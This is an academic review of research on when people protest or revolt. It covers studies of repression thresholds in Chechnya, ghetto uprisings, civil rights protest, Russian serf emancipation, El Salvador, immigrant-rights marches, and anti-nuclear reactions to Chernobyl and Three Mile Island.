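Zhukov (2022) proposes an explanation for the inverted U in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*. He assumes that civilians in a war mainly want to be safe, and that they support whichever side makes it more dangerous to help its enemy. Each side therefore tries to inflict more losses than the other, and the side with worse information has to use more force to do so. If three in four of the rebels' bullets hit government supporters, but only one in four of the government's bullets hits a rebel supporter, the government must fire three times as many to inflict equal losses, and many of the bullets that miss rebel supporters may hit bystanders. The rebels can respond to each escalation until they can no longer replace their losses, at which point civilians abandon them and the rebellion collapses.

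He tested this with reports of violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, collected by the Russian human rights organization Memorial. The reports cover 35,130 incidents of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 of rebel violence. For each of 14 districts, he compared the number of government operations in one month with the number of rebel attacks in the next. Governments don't choose at random where to use force, so he weighted the data to make districts and months with different levels of repression more alike in their recorded circumstances.

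One of his models fits a smooth curve. It predicts fewer than one rebel attack after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and fewer than one again after a month with 250. A second model allows a sudden break, estimated at 187 operations a month, where the predicted number of rebel attacks falls from 297 to under 20.

The exact threshold is very uncertain. The model predicts a peak more than four times as high as the largest number of rebel attacks recorded in any district in one month, which was 64. Districts saw an average of 17 government operations a month, and very few months came near 187. The smooth curve, which fitted the district data slightly better, gives more believable numbers, but its downward half also depends on a few extreme months. Attacks might also have fallen because fighters died or moved to a neighbouring district, rather than because people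 were deterred.

Zhukov then looked for the same pattern in 71 countries, using four collections of data on political violence. Depending on the collection, opposition activity rose and then fell as repression increased in 60% to 94% of countries with the smooth curve, and in 65% to 96% with the sudden break. Similar results from four sources make it less likely that Chechnya is an exception, though he adjusted less thoroughly for differences in circumstances in this analysis. The level at which repression began to deter varied greatly between countries. Many governments never reach it, and Zhukov suggests that this is why repression so often seems to backfire.

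Governments that watch their citizens closely may need less violence. In countries with many secret police agencies, the typical threshold was 5.7 standard deviations above the average level of repression, compared with 11.5 in countries with fewer. In the second model, the thresholds were 1.3 and 3.9. Few arrests and few protests may therefore mean either that people are content or that they expect to be caught if they protest.

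These results are about armed conflict. Earlier research on the inverted U dealt mainly with protest, but mostly relied on national figures and indirect measures of coercion. Zhukov's international data include riots and protests, but he counts them together with rebel attacks, so his findings can't show how much repression it takes to stop a peaceful march.

### The people who did not revolt

Ghetto uprisings were rare. Finkel counted them in only 30 of 1,005 ghettos, and even in eastern Poland 93% of ghettos had none. Someone who knew only the famous Warsaw uprising might conclude that people facing certain death will fight. Einwohner and Maher avoided the worst of this selection problem by including two places without resistance, but half of their cases are revolts, compared with 3% of all ghettos.

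People in ghettos that had no uprising may still have acted in other ways. Finkel's definition leaves out individual resistance and anything that took place outside the ghetto walls. Communists in the ghettos generally preferred to smuggle people into the forests, which saved lives, while Zionists more often wanted to fight inside the ghetto for the sake of Jewish honour. Other people hid, escaped, prayed or took their own lives. Some groups may also have planned revolts that are now unknown, because undergrounds tried to leave no written trace and the Germans often killed all their members.

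Finkel reports that ghetto uprisings were virtually always a last resort, during what was or seemed to be the ghetto's final liquidation. Until then, people who stayed passive could hope to be spared, and a failed revolt might have killed them sooner. The timing is good evidence that people compared the two risks, and that most thought passivity was safer until very near the end. By then many were starving, few had weapons, and the strongest had often already died or been deported.

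People still free ride and struggle to coordinate even when everyone in their group faces the same terrible fate. Finkel cites research by Andrew Marcum and David Skarbek on the ships that carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The captives had every reason to revolt but seldom did, and revolts were more likely on smaller ships.

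## Across places and periods, do openings or threats better predict protest?

The captives on a slave ship faced an overwhelming threat with almost no chance of success. In ordinary politics, threat and the chance of success vary across places and years, so researchers can see which conditions coincide with more protests.

### Forty-three cities

In his study of American cities, Eisinger used several measures of how open each local government was. An elected mayor has to please voters, while a professional manager answers to the council that hired him, so Eisinger counted having a mayor as an open feature. Of the 17 cities with mayors, 65% had at least three protests in six months, compared with 31% of the 26 cities with managers. Other features gave these correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1:

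| Feature of the city | Eisinger's reading | Correlation with number of protests |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | Neither open nor closed | 0.46 |
| Mayor instead of manager | Open | 0.35 |
| Black share of council seats, relative to Black share of population | Open | 0.30 (Black protests only) |
| More managers, proprietors and officials in the workforce | Open | −0.30 |
| Council elections by ward | Open | −0.01 |
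| Higher crime rate | Closed | 0.34 |

Cities where Black residents had a fair share of council seats had more Black protest than cities where they did not, which is good evidence that protest is not simply a response to being shut out. The outcomes also fit Eisinger's picture of governments that would listen but were slow to act. Officials met or spoke with protesters in 69 of the 120 protests and made concessions in 18.

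The evidence that protest peaks in cities with a mix of open and closed features is weaker. The cities with the most protests had mayors but elected at least some of their councillors city-wide, which Eisinger counted as a closed feature. But the fall in protest among cities with every open feature is based on very few cases. Population predicted protest better than any measure of opportunity, and Eisinger's adjusted figures for mayors control for other features of government but not for population.

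Eisinger's treatment of crime shows how flexible the idea of an opening can be. He first suggested that a high crime rate might make it harder to organize people. When he found that cities with more crime had more protest, he interpreted high crime as a sign that a government was too weak to solve its city's problems, and therefore as a closed feature. That may be right, but he settled on this interpretation after seeing the result, and it made the cities with frequent protest look more like a mix of open and closed features. He was cautious about the overall finding, writing that opportunities play "only one small part" in causing protest.

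Eisinger's study had no measure of threat. He suggested that middle-class homeowners might protest if a new motorway threatened their houses, but he didn't record which cities were planning one.

Eisinger left out riots, but Lieske, in *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities*, analysed 334 disorders in 119 cities between 1967 and 1969. He compared two explanations, disorganized neighbourhoods and closed, unresponsive government, and found some support for both.

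### The civil rights movement over time

Doug McAdam's study of the civil rights movement has an advantage over Eisinger's because it follows one group as its surroundings changed. McAdam used the index of the *New York Times* to count the movement's actions each year. The order of events fits the opportunity account, since the openings he pointed to, including the Supreme Court's ruling of May 1954, came before the Montgomery bus boycott began in December 1955.

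Close elections may have helped too. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) report in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* that McAdam and others argued that narrow margins in presidential elections and in Congress in the 1950s and early 1960s led politicians to relax repression and propose civil rights laws. A party in a close race has a reason to seek support from a group it would otherwise ignore.

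With one movement in one country, it is hard to tell which changes mattered most. Migration, the decline of cotton and friendlier court rulings all moved in the same direction for decades, while Black churches and other organizations were also growing. These slow changes also can't explain why the Montgomery bus boycott began in a particular week, which had more to do with the arrest of Rosa Parks.

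### The emancipation of the Russian serfs

A government can also create an opening on purpose. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below, and five years later he freed the serfs. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) tested whether the reform brought the calm he wanted.

Finkel and his co-authors took records of 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle by Soviet historians. They compared serfs with peasants living on land owned by the state or the royal family, whom the 1861 reform did not directly affect. A large majority of this second group were state peasants, who had gained legal freedom decades earlier. If a bad harvest or better record-keeping had caused a rise in recorded unrest, the rise should have appeared in both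 groups.

Disturbances rose only among the serfs. In 1861 and 1862, they refused to work, pay or accept the terms of liberation about 8.2 times as often as in the previous decade, which meant more than eight extra refusals per province each year. Theft and violence by serfs roughly quadrupled. Among the other peasants, both kinds of disturbance fell slightly, but the declines could easily be due to chance. From 1863 onwards, refusals by former serfs fell to about 21% below their level before the reform.

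Officials reported to the tsar on peasant affairs more often between 1858 and 1862, which is the most obvious reason to doubt the recorded rise in unrest. But when Finkel and colleagues compared 1861 and 1862 only with the three years before, refusals by serfs still rose by about 270%. The rise was also large in the files of the political police, who kept records throughout the period.

This is strong evidence that the reform caused unrest, but not that it did so by making protest easier or safer. Serfs were no freer to leave their villages than before, and the state, which used more than 80 regiments to put down disturbances, was just as able to repress them. In the inequality p(G + D) > C, the reform seems to have left C, what a person risks or gives up by acting, roughly unchanged.

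Emancipation gave Russia's serfs personal freedom but also created losses. They could buy the fields they farmed only if the landowner agreed to sell, and they then owed the state payments for 49 years. Landowners drew up the charters that fixed each village's land and obligations, and many kept the best fields for themselves. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. Of 387 disturbances over emancipation in 1861 and 1862, 350 arose from dissatisfaction with its terms.

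These disturbances were more common where the soil was better. Finkel and colleagues estimate that a province with entirely fertile soil had 2.2 more of them per 100,000 serfs than a province with none, though the standard error is 1.1. Better land meant peasants had more to lose but also more to hope for, so this result doesn't separate threat from opportunity.

The reform may also have raised the peasants' estimate of p, their chance of success. Many believed that the tsar sided with them against the nobles and could not have meant them to lose land, and some expected him to announce a second, real liberation. Finkel and his co-authors could not observe these expectations directly, but 30 disturbances in 1861 and 1862, and 33 more in 1863, were tied to hopes of a second liberation.

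Finkel and Gehlbach later developed the idea that a reform becomes the standard by which people judge its results. In a book on reform and rebellion, they argue that this is especially dangerous in weak states, which must leave reform to local people who benefit from the existing order. *The Tocqueville Paradox* presents a formal model of the argument. When local elites largely control a reform, a more ambitious promise leads them to deliver more, but it also makes rebellion more likely. In prospect theory's terms, the promise moves the reference point, so a peasant may count promised land that he didn't get as a loss.

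### Militias, students and economic decline

The clearest examples of protest in response to threat come from groups whose opponents were gaining power. Jenkins and colleagues report that Nella Van Dyke and Sarah Soule found more right-wing patriot and militia groups where unemployment was higher, and that the presence of women in state legislatures also helped to mobilize these groups. The unemployment finding fits the threat account easily, but the finding about women legislators fits only if militia supporters saw women's political gains as their own loss.

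In a study of American student protest between 1930 and 1990, Van Dyke found more protest under Republican presidents and governors, whom she regarded as a threat to the students. She also found more protest when different parties controlled parts of the federal government, which is usually considered an opening. Students therefore seem to have responded to both threats and openings.

In *Economic Breakdown and Collective Action* (2017), Neal Caren, Sarah Gaby and Catherine Herrold compared protests and riots across many countries over several decades and found more of them when economies declined. Their comparison includes countries whose economies declined without unrest, so it avoids the selection problem in Almeida's catalogue of protests. But a slump can also divide a government or discredit a ruling party, so some of the apparent effect of the threat may come from these openings.

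### The older dispute over hardship

Scholars debated economic decline as a cause of revolt long before they called it a "threat". In *Toward a Theory of Revolution*, the sociologist James Davies (1962) proposed that people are most likely to revolt when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp decline. People come to expect further improvement during the good years, and their expectations keep rising for a while after conditions worsen. The gap between what they expect and what they get then becomes intolerable. The theory became known as the J-curve because living conditions, plotted over time, look like an upside-down J.

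Davies's main examples were Dorr's Rebellion in Rhode Island in 1842, the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. All three were revolts, so they can't show how often the same rise and fall occurred without one. Expectations are also hard to measure afterward.

David Snyder and Charles Tilly (1972) tried a stricter test in *Hardship and Collective Violence in France, 1830 to 1960*. They compared the amount of collective violence in each year, whether quiet or violent, with measures of hardship such as food prices and industrial output. Hardship did not reliably predict violence. Government repression and national political activity, such as elections, were better predictors.

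The result counts against a simple link between hard times and revolt. It is weaker evidence against the threat account, because a national price index can't show whether people in a particular town were about to lose their livelihood. The study also measured violence, so a peaceful march against a wage cut would not have counted. Tilly's own explanation is that only highly mobilized groups respond quickly to a decline, so hardship could still matter where people are already organized.

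Later research on unemployment is also mixed. Jenkins and colleagues cite studies that found fewer strikes and more protest by homeless people when unemployment rose, and no connection between Black unemployment and the riots of the 1960s. Strikers and homeless people may respond differently because high unemployment makes strikers easier to replace, which raises the cost of striking and lowers the chance of winning. Homeless people have no job to lose. The same hardship can therefore increase D for both groups but change p and C only for strikers.

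### How do researchers decide what counts as an opening?

An opening for one group may be a threat to another. The election of more women would be an opening for a feminist organization, but Van Dyke and Soule considered it a threat to militias. Researchers can avoid confusion by deciding whose point of view to use before they count protests.

Opportunities and threats are harder to tell apart when one condition could plausibly be either for the same group. To explain African-American protest, Jenkins and colleagues counted re-election campaigns by Republican presidents as opportunities until 1964 and as threats from 1968. They did so because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad during the early Cold War, which gave Eisenhower's administration an incentive to support civil rights, while Republican presidents from 1968 appealed to conservative white voters in the South. But Eisenhower,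 in 1956, was the only Republican president to run for re-election between 1948 and 1964. If the measure includes only such campaigns, its supposed effect as an opportunity depends on a single election.

Political allies pose a similar problem for the theory. Debra Minkoff found that a stronger Democratic Party in Congress was associated with more African-American protest but less feminist protest. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that African Americans were politically excluded when they began to protest, so a powerful ally raised their hopes, whereas the women's movement already had access to Congress and the White House and could use quieter methods. This explanation is sensible and resembles Eisinger's view that protest is rare where access is easy. But without such an account in advance, the theory could explain either result, because researchers could say that allies encourage people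 if protest rose and that allies make protest unnecessary if it fell.

Meyer and Minkoff describe the theory's promise as predicting when activists make claims, what they ask for and how they do it. To make such predictions, researchers have to specify which political changes should affect which group before they look at what the group did. In *Contention in Context*, a collection of essays on well-known movements and revolutions, Jeff Goodwin, James Jasper and their contributors argue that many of these arose without any clear expansion of political opportunities. Such case reviews can show that an opening is not always necessary, but measuring how much more protest openings tend to produce also requires cases where nobody protested.

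People may also act on an opening that isn't there. In *Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory* (1996), a study of the Iranian revolution of 1979, Charles Kurzman argued that the shah's state was not especially vulnerable by the usual measures when mass protest began. It still had a large army that could and did fire on crowds, and many Iranians knew this. They joined the protests because they believed the opposition had grown strong enough to win anyway.

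That belief can be partly self-fulfilling. If each person expects a million others to march, a million may march, and soldiers who could disperse a small crowd may be unable or unwilling to stop them. A researcher who looked only at the condition of the army would estimate a low p, while the protesters, expecting one another to turn out, would correctly estimate a higher one. These beliefs are difficult to measure before the outcome is known, and later accounts may be unreliable because people who took part in a successful revolution may remember having been more confident than they were.

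The Russian peasants also acted partly on a supposed opening, the tsar's sympathy, but they were less successful. Alexander personally tried to convince them that no further reform was coming, and the army suppressed their protests. In both countries, a study that relied only on observable political conditions would miss part of why people protested. Asking what people believed would fill that gap, but nearly everyone who protests must see some point in it, so their participation alone is not evidence that anything had improved.

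### Measuring both at once

A fairer comparison requires a study that includes together openings, threats and existing hardships. Jenkins and colleagues attempted this with yearly counts of African-American protests from 1948 to 1997. Earlier research had mostly covered 1955 to 1980, so their longer series also includes quieter years.

They found that several kinds of opening predicted more protest. Protest was more frequent when different parties controlled parts of the government, when northern Democrats were strong, and during the Republican campaigns of the 1950s. It was less frequent as African Americans gained seats in Congress, which gave them an easier way to press their demands. This last result seems to conflict with Eisinger's finding of more Black protest where Black residents were better represented. The two may be compatible if gaining some power encourages protest and gaining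 a larger or more secure share replaces it, but he compared city councils in a single summer and autumn, while they followed Congress over fifty years.

Protest also increased with hardship, as measured by the income gap between Black and white Americans and by American deaths in Vietnam, a war that many Black leaders regarded as a racial injustice. It rose with Black unemployment too, but only from low to middling levels. Jenkins and his co-authors had suggested that very high unemployment might deprive communities of the resources they need to protest.

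Their summary of what increased protest omits the one condition they had labelled a threat, Republican re-election campaigns from 1968. Threats may still have mattered, because the study classed unemployment as a grievance, while Almeida includes economic problems among the structural threats. If rising unemployment made employed people fear for their own jobs, the result is partly an effect of threat. A long-standing income gap, by contrast, is closer to a grievance.

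The series also has only 50 yearly observations for a long list of possible causes. Black protest was concentrated in the 1960s, so anything else that peaked then, such as Democratic strength or the war, will tend to be correlated with it. This makes the estimates for individual causes less secure than the general finding that neither openings nor hardships alone explain the series.

In *The mobilizing effect of threat and opportunity*, Lindstedt (2015) studied where Occupy movement groups formed across counties in the continental United States. More unequal counties were more likely to have a group, even after he accounted for local resources and political opportunities. There was less evidence that groups formed in response to rising unemployment or falling household income.

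Lindstedt treats all three as economic threats and suggests that people responded to the one that matched the movement's complaint about inequality. But rising unemployment and falling income are losses, while inequality in a county may be long-standing. By the definitions used here, his strongest result concerns a grievance, and the two measures closest to threats were weaker predictors. Militias, by contrast, were more common where unemployment was high, which also suggests that the same economic condition can help some movements recruit but not others. Forming a group is an early step towards protest, and a county with one Occupy group could have had few supporters or many.

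These studies indicate that openings and hardships can both increase protest, and that their effects differ between groups. They don't establish which predicts protest better, because a friendlier Congress and a higher unemployment rate have no common unit. A larger coefficient for one may reflect only how the researcher measured each.

They also do little to test the most distinctive implication of p(G + D) > C, that a threat and an opening should each matter more when the other is present. Testing this with protest counts would require comparing how much protest followed in places that faced the same loss but had different chances of stopping it.

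## What turns a threat into organized protest?

A threat and an opportunity can also reinforce each other when they come years apart. People may use a period of relative freedom to build unions and associations, and still have them when the government begins to take that freedom away. El Salvador went through this sequence between 1962 and 1981. *Opportunity organizations and threat-induced contention* (Almeida, 2003) uses protest records, archives and earlier histories to trace how one wave of protest helped make a later one possible.

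### El Salvador's two protest waves

Army officers had dominated El Salvador's government since 1931. In the 1960s they kept the presidency but let opposition parties compete in legislative and mayoral elections, and in 1964 a Christian Democrat, José Napoleón Duarte, became mayor of the capital. Almeida argues that access to institutions and competitive elections gave the regime's opponents a reason to form lasting civic organizations. Under a closed regime, a teachers' association has no one to lobby and may attract the police. It becomes worth founding once some officials will listen and some parties want votes. Schoolteachers founded a national union in 1965 and struck in 1968 and 1971. Protesters in this first wave mostly wanted reforms.

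The government then closed this political opening. In 1972 it declared its own candidate the winner of a fraudulent presidential election against Duarte, and in 1977 it rigged another. The security forces killed more and more protesters and organizers. Almeida identifies three threats that grew in these years: economic problems that people blamed on the state, the erosion of rights, and repression.

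Protest grew as well, and became more disruptive and violent. Teachers, students and peasants formed coalitions such as the Popular Revolutionary Bloc, founded in 1975, whose members occupied churches, ministries and embassies. In January 1980 well over 100,000 people marched through San Salvador. By 1981 mass killings had ended most street protest, much as Zhukov's threshold would suggest, and the country was in a civil war.

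The threat Salvadorans faced in 1979 produced the second wave of protest, but they had a teachers' union and peasant organizations to respond with in large part because of the earlier opening. A study that matches each year's protests only with that year's conditions will miss this delayed effect. A government that liberalizes and then cracks down may therefore face more resistance than one that was repressive all along.

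A group acts when p(G + D) > C, where p is its chance of success, G the possible gain, D the threatened loss and C the cost of acting. Organizations raise p, because a national strike is more likely to succeed than a strike at one school, and they can lower C, because members share costs and warn each other of danger. Suppose that under an open government a group has a 0.4 chance of winning a gain worth 10, at a cost of 3. The left side is 4, so the group acts. The government then becomes less open and threatens a loss of 20. The chance of success falls to 0.2 and the cost rises to 5, but the left side rises to 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the group acts again. A group that never had the chance to organize might have only a 0.1 chance of success. The left side is then 3, which is less than the cost of 5, so that group does not act against the same threat.

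One country's history can't show how large this effect is. Nobody knows how much protest El Salvador would have had in the late 1970s without the freer decade before it, and the government's reforms were not the only source of organization. Catholic priests also brought peasants together, and guerrilla groups recruited among students and union members. Almeida's sequence still explains the second wave better than threat alone does, because it accounts for who was able to respond.

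### What people already have when the threat arrives

In his later chapter on threat, Almeida uses the term "resource infrastructure" for what a group can draw on, including people, organizations, money, technical skills, experience of earlier campaigns and support from sympathetic allies. Some places have much more of it than others, which he thinks partly explains why so many threats lead to no campaign.

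His own research on Central America found that municipalities were more likely to join campaigns against free-market reforms if they had more public offices, highways, universities, labour associations, left-wing parties and non-governmental organizations. The state provided some of this infrastructure. Protesters may later block a highway it built for trade or organize in a university it built to train officials.

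The same was true of the Occupy movement, although it prided itself on having no formal leaders. Almeida cites Vasi and Suh's study of more than 900 American cities, which found that the movement's camps benefited from universities and progressive communities, where activists had meeting places and already knew one another. Such studies can't entirely separate the effect of organization from that of opinion, since a university town probably has more people who agree with the protesters as well as more places for them to meet.

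### One bill, hundreds of cities

The effect of organization is easier to see in the American immigrant-rights marches of 2006 because the threat came from a single bill. Immigration officers usually detain people a few at a time, so a deportation that devastates one family may not seem urgent to the family next door. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2005, would have made millions of undocumented immigrants criminals on the same day. They shared a danger and a deadline, and they could see that Congress was responsible and could still stop the bill.

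Between February and May 2006 people demonstrated in hundreds of cities and towns, and some rallies reportedly drew up to a million. The bill would have applied everywhere, so it alone can't explain why people marched in some places and not in others. Almeida cites a national study in which Bloemraad, Voss and Lee found that the marches tended to take place where an earlier campaign had been active. In that campaign, the 2003 "freedom rides" named after those of the civil rights movement, immigrant workers and their supporters crossed the country by bus to demand better treatment. Organizers who had raised money, found volunteers and worked with local churches and unions for the rides could do so again three years later.

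The freedom rides may not have contributed to the marches, since cities with many immigrants and strong unions were likely to have both. Mora's comparison of four low-income cities in California's Central Valley partly addresses this problem, because the cities were in the same region and had similar economic troubles. Those with denser activist networks before 2006 kept protesting much longer than the others.

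Four cities are a small sample, but the finding suggests that starting a protest and sustaining one may require different things. An alarming enough bill might draw a large crowd once, even in a city with few activists. To keep the protests going, someone has to arrange the next one, find lawyers for people who lose their jobs for marching, and persuade tired volunteers to come back.

### Places that had a reason to protest and didn't

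The marches, like most of Almeida's examples, are cases in which people acted. In *To Act or Not to Act*, Wright and Boudet also included places where no movement formed. They studied 20 American communities facing controversial proposals for large energy projects and found that movements emerged in only 10.

Wright and Boudet argue that residents' motivation to oppose a project depends more on their community's circumstances than on objective measures of the threat, and that residents also need the capability to act. In a hypothetical case, a new gas terminal might seem familiar to a town that depends on refinery wages but disastrous to one that depends on tourism, even if engineers calculated the same risk of explosion for both.

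Even a count of ten movements may exaggerate how much opposition there was, since a movement can be small. McAdam and Boudet (2012) describe the overall level of opposition as very low in *Putting social movements in their place*, which includes a comparison of 20 communities chosen for risky energy projects.

Boudet, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Site Fights*, extended the comparison to 11 oil and gas pipelines in 16 developing countries. They used a method called fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions in a small number of cases. Each case receives a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it fits a description, such as "the company consulted the public" or "people opposed the project". A condition X counts as necessary for an outcome Y if the outcome rarely scores higher than the condition. The usual measure is

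consistency = Σ min(X, Y) ÷ Σ Y,

with each sum running over all the cases.

Suppose three pipelines score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for opposition, and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 for consultation. Taking the smaller of each pipeline's two scores gives 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.6. Dividing this by the sum of the opposition scores, 1.7, gives a consistency of about 0.94. Researchers often treat a condition as necessary if its consistency is above 0.9. A necessary condition may still not be enough to produce the outcome, as in the third pipeline, which had a lot of consultation but little opposition.

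Boudet and colleagues found two necessary conditions for opposition, Western funding and public consultation, and classed both as political opportunities. They also linked opposition to a lack of compensation for the host country and to some environmental or social harm, which didn't have to be very significant. So in these cases, a modest threat could be enough when people also had political opportunities.

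Western funding plausibly helps protesters because villagers whose government is unresponsive may still be able to embarrass a Western bank if campaigners in the bank's own country take up the cause. Consultation helps people organize by telling them what a company is planning and bringing them into the same room. But companies may also consult more carefully where they already expect trouble, which could partly explain the link between consultation and protest. With only 11 pipelines, a condition may also look necessary simply because almost every project had it.

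The result for compensation suggests that people don't always protest to prevent harm. *Extractive Conflicts in the Developing World* makes this point about mines and other projects that extract natural resources. Some people act together to avoid damage to their land or way of life, while others want a larger share of the jobs and money a project brings. The same roadblock can serve both purposes. In the inequality, the damage belongs in D and the hoped-for share in G. A researcher who assumes that every protest against a mine is a response to threat will overstate the effect of threat.

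### Who is to blame for a radioactive cloud?

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 exposed much of Europe to the same kind of danger within days. Research had found a sharp local rise in protest after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If danger by itself caused protest, neighbouring countries should have reacted similarly to Chernobyl. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, tested this by counting the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries.

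Protest rose sharply in West Germany, where people sabotaged electricity pylons as well as holding mass demonstrations. Participation also rose considerably in Switzerland, but remained lower per capita than in West Germany. France had slightly more protests but no significant rise in participants, and the Netherlands had no detectable change. Germans demonstrated in Saarbrücken against the French power station at Cattenom, which went unchallenged in France.

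Nobody could see or feel the radiation, so people depended on others to tell them how much danger they were in. German parents near the Rhine bridge at Kehl heard that their children must not play on the grass, while French authorities across the river declared lettuces very similar to those in Germany harmless. The French government claimed that the cloud had stopped at the border, and few people in authority contradicted it. The German federal government also tried to reassure people, but state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned the sale or consumption of fresh vegetables. According to an interview with Clean Energy Wire, Germany's large anti-nuclear movement had already made independent information available, and some people went out with their own Geiger counters.

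Protest depends on both information about a danger and attribution, the judgement that a particular actor caused the harm and could be made to stop it. The Chernobyl reactor was Soviet, and no Western European government could have made it safe. But German activists had a suitable target in the nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, which the Bavarian state government was determined to finish. Less than a month before the Chernobyl accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated against the plant. The Social Democrats already opposed it, and some politicians in the governing parties were having doubts. Activists could therefore connect a distant accident with a local decision that they had some chance of changing.

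The Dutch movement had largely dissolved after failing to close the country's two nuclear stations in 1981. The government's plan to build two more might have given it a new target, but with an election approaching, the government quickly postponed the decision. Only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The Swiss government postponed its most controversial nuclear project in October 1986, which seems to have kept protest there from growing further. Both postponements removed the immediate threat that had given people a reason to protest.

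Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that differences in exposure don't explain these reactions. They are probably right that exposure alone isn't enough, but the data from their four countries don't rule out some effect. Germany and Switzerland had higher average radiation doses in the first year than France and the Netherlands, and they also had higher participation in protests. The best evidence for their conclusion is that the German response was larger than the Swiss one, though both countries had intermediate doses, and that there were mass demonstrations at Brokdorf in northern Germany, where fallout was light. Doses also varied enormously within countries, and in some parts of France radiation reached 400 times its normal level.

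### Why the same argument convinced some countries

Sociologists use "framing" to mean presenting a problem by identifying what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. David Snow and his colleagues argued that people will join a movement only if its framing fits the way they see the world. Framing seems more convincing when it matches events and people's own experience, so one might expect the most opposition to nuclear power in countries with many nuclear power stations.

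Koopmans and Duyvendak found nearly the reverse. They compared surveys from 1978 and 1987 with how much of its 1974 nuclear power plan each country had carried out. They measured net opposition as the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity in 1988, as % of the share planned in 1974 | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 |
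|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 132 | 12 | 6 |
| France | 103 | 2 | −3 |
| Switzerland | 84 | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 72 | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 44 | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 11 | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 0 | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 0 | −3 | 49 |

Opposition fell only in Belgium and France, the two countries that had exceeded their plans. Activists' choice of words probably doesn't explain this, because movements across Europe used many of the same slogans and symbols. French activists had even invented the argument that nuclear power would lead to a police state, but the argument became much more influential in Germany. National character doesn't explain it well either, because France had the strongest anti-nuclear movement in Europe in the 1970s, and Germans had learned from it.

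Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people who found no way to influence nuclear policy eventually stopped seeing it as a problem. Living with a danger that seems both serious and unstoppable is uncomfortable, and deciding that it isn't so serious may be easier. In the inequality, p and D are separate quantities, but here a low chance of success also reduces the loss that people believe they face. Low public concern may then result partly from earlier defeats, in which case a government would be wrong to treat it as consent.

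Two surveys nine years apart can't establish that events happened in this order. Denmark fits well, since its parliament dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985. But Italian voters rejected nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, after Chernobyl, and the last stations closed later. Much of the change in Italian opinion therefore probably came before the victory that supposedly caused it. Italy was also among the countries with the highest doses of radiation, so the danger itself may have changed people's minds. Britain also fits poorly, because its programme shrank mainly through problems in the industry, and protesters contributed little.

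People's beliefs about those around them also affect whether they act. Beyerlein and Andrews (2011), in *Black Voting During the Civil Rights Movement*, used a 1961 survey of more than 600 Black Southerners to study who voted in the 1960 presidential election, when many risked their jobs or safety by voting. Those who saw solidarity in the Black community were more likely to vote, as were those who saw repression of politically active Black people. Those who believed that white people supported integration, which might have seemed an opportunity, were no more likely to vote.

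The survey took place after the election, so voting may have influenced some of the answers. A man who had queued with his neighbours at the polling station while a hostile sheriff watched had seen both solidarity and repression. Still, confidence in one's own community predicted action better than confidence in sympathetic outsiders did.

### Can severe harm create its own organizations?

Someone who thinks threat is the main cause of protest could reply that harm may lead people to organize. People who lose something vital have a strong reason to find others in the same position, even if they have never been to a meeting. In El Salvador, mothers and other relatives of people the security forces had killed, imprisoned or abducted formed the committee COMADRES in 1977, long after the political opening of the 1960s had ended. Repression gave them a common purpose, and many of them met while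 searching for missing relatives.

Almeida notes that from the 1980s thousands of local movements appeared in the United States and elsewhere over dangers such as incinerators, waste dumps and chemical leaks. Surely not all of these places already had an environmental organization.

This reply is right that people don't need a ready-made protest group, but they usually need some way to find and trust one another. COMADRES, for example, had help from the Catholic archdiocese. Residents of a polluted neighbourhood may already share a school or a church, while renters scattered across a large city, each breathing slightly dirtier air, have no comparable place to learn that others are ill too.

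The less organized of the four Central Valley cities did not catch up with the others within a few months, despite fear of the 2006 bill. This suggests a limit to how quickly threat can create lasting networks where organization is lacking. The cities might have caught up if the danger had continued for years.

### Conditions that help people organize against a threat

The cases above support the following conditions, with varying degrees of confidence. None is likely to be enough by itself.

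- **Existing ties and skills.** Salvadorans could resist in the late 1970s partly because they had organized in the 1960s, and earlier activism helped sustain the marches of 2006.
- **A danger that many people face at once.** The immigration bill gave millions of people the same reason to act at the same time.
- **Someone to blame who can stop the harm.** German activists could do nothing about Chernobyl, but they could try to stop Wackersdorf.
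- **A decision that is still open.** Dutch and Swiss protests had less to aim at once their governments postponed new nuclear projects.
- **A source of outside pressure or information.** Pipeline opponents could use Western funders and public consultations, and Germans could check official reassurances against other sources.
- **Belief that action can work and that others will join.** Black Southerners who saw solidarity around them were more likely to vote, while the French and Belgians may have stopped worrying about nuclear power partly because they could not stop it.

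## Why do sudden harms provoke protest more readily than slow ones?

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, but roughly 144,000 people left, far more than he had advised to go. The sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) studied what followed in *Resource Mobilization and Citizen Protest in Communities around Three Mile Island*. Many of his colleagues assumed that every society has plenty of grievances, so protest depends mainly on having the money, time and organization to act on them. Around Three Mile Island these resources had hardly changed in a week, but the grievance was new. Walsh called it a suddenly imposed grievance, meaning an unexpected harm that arrives all at once from an identifiable source.

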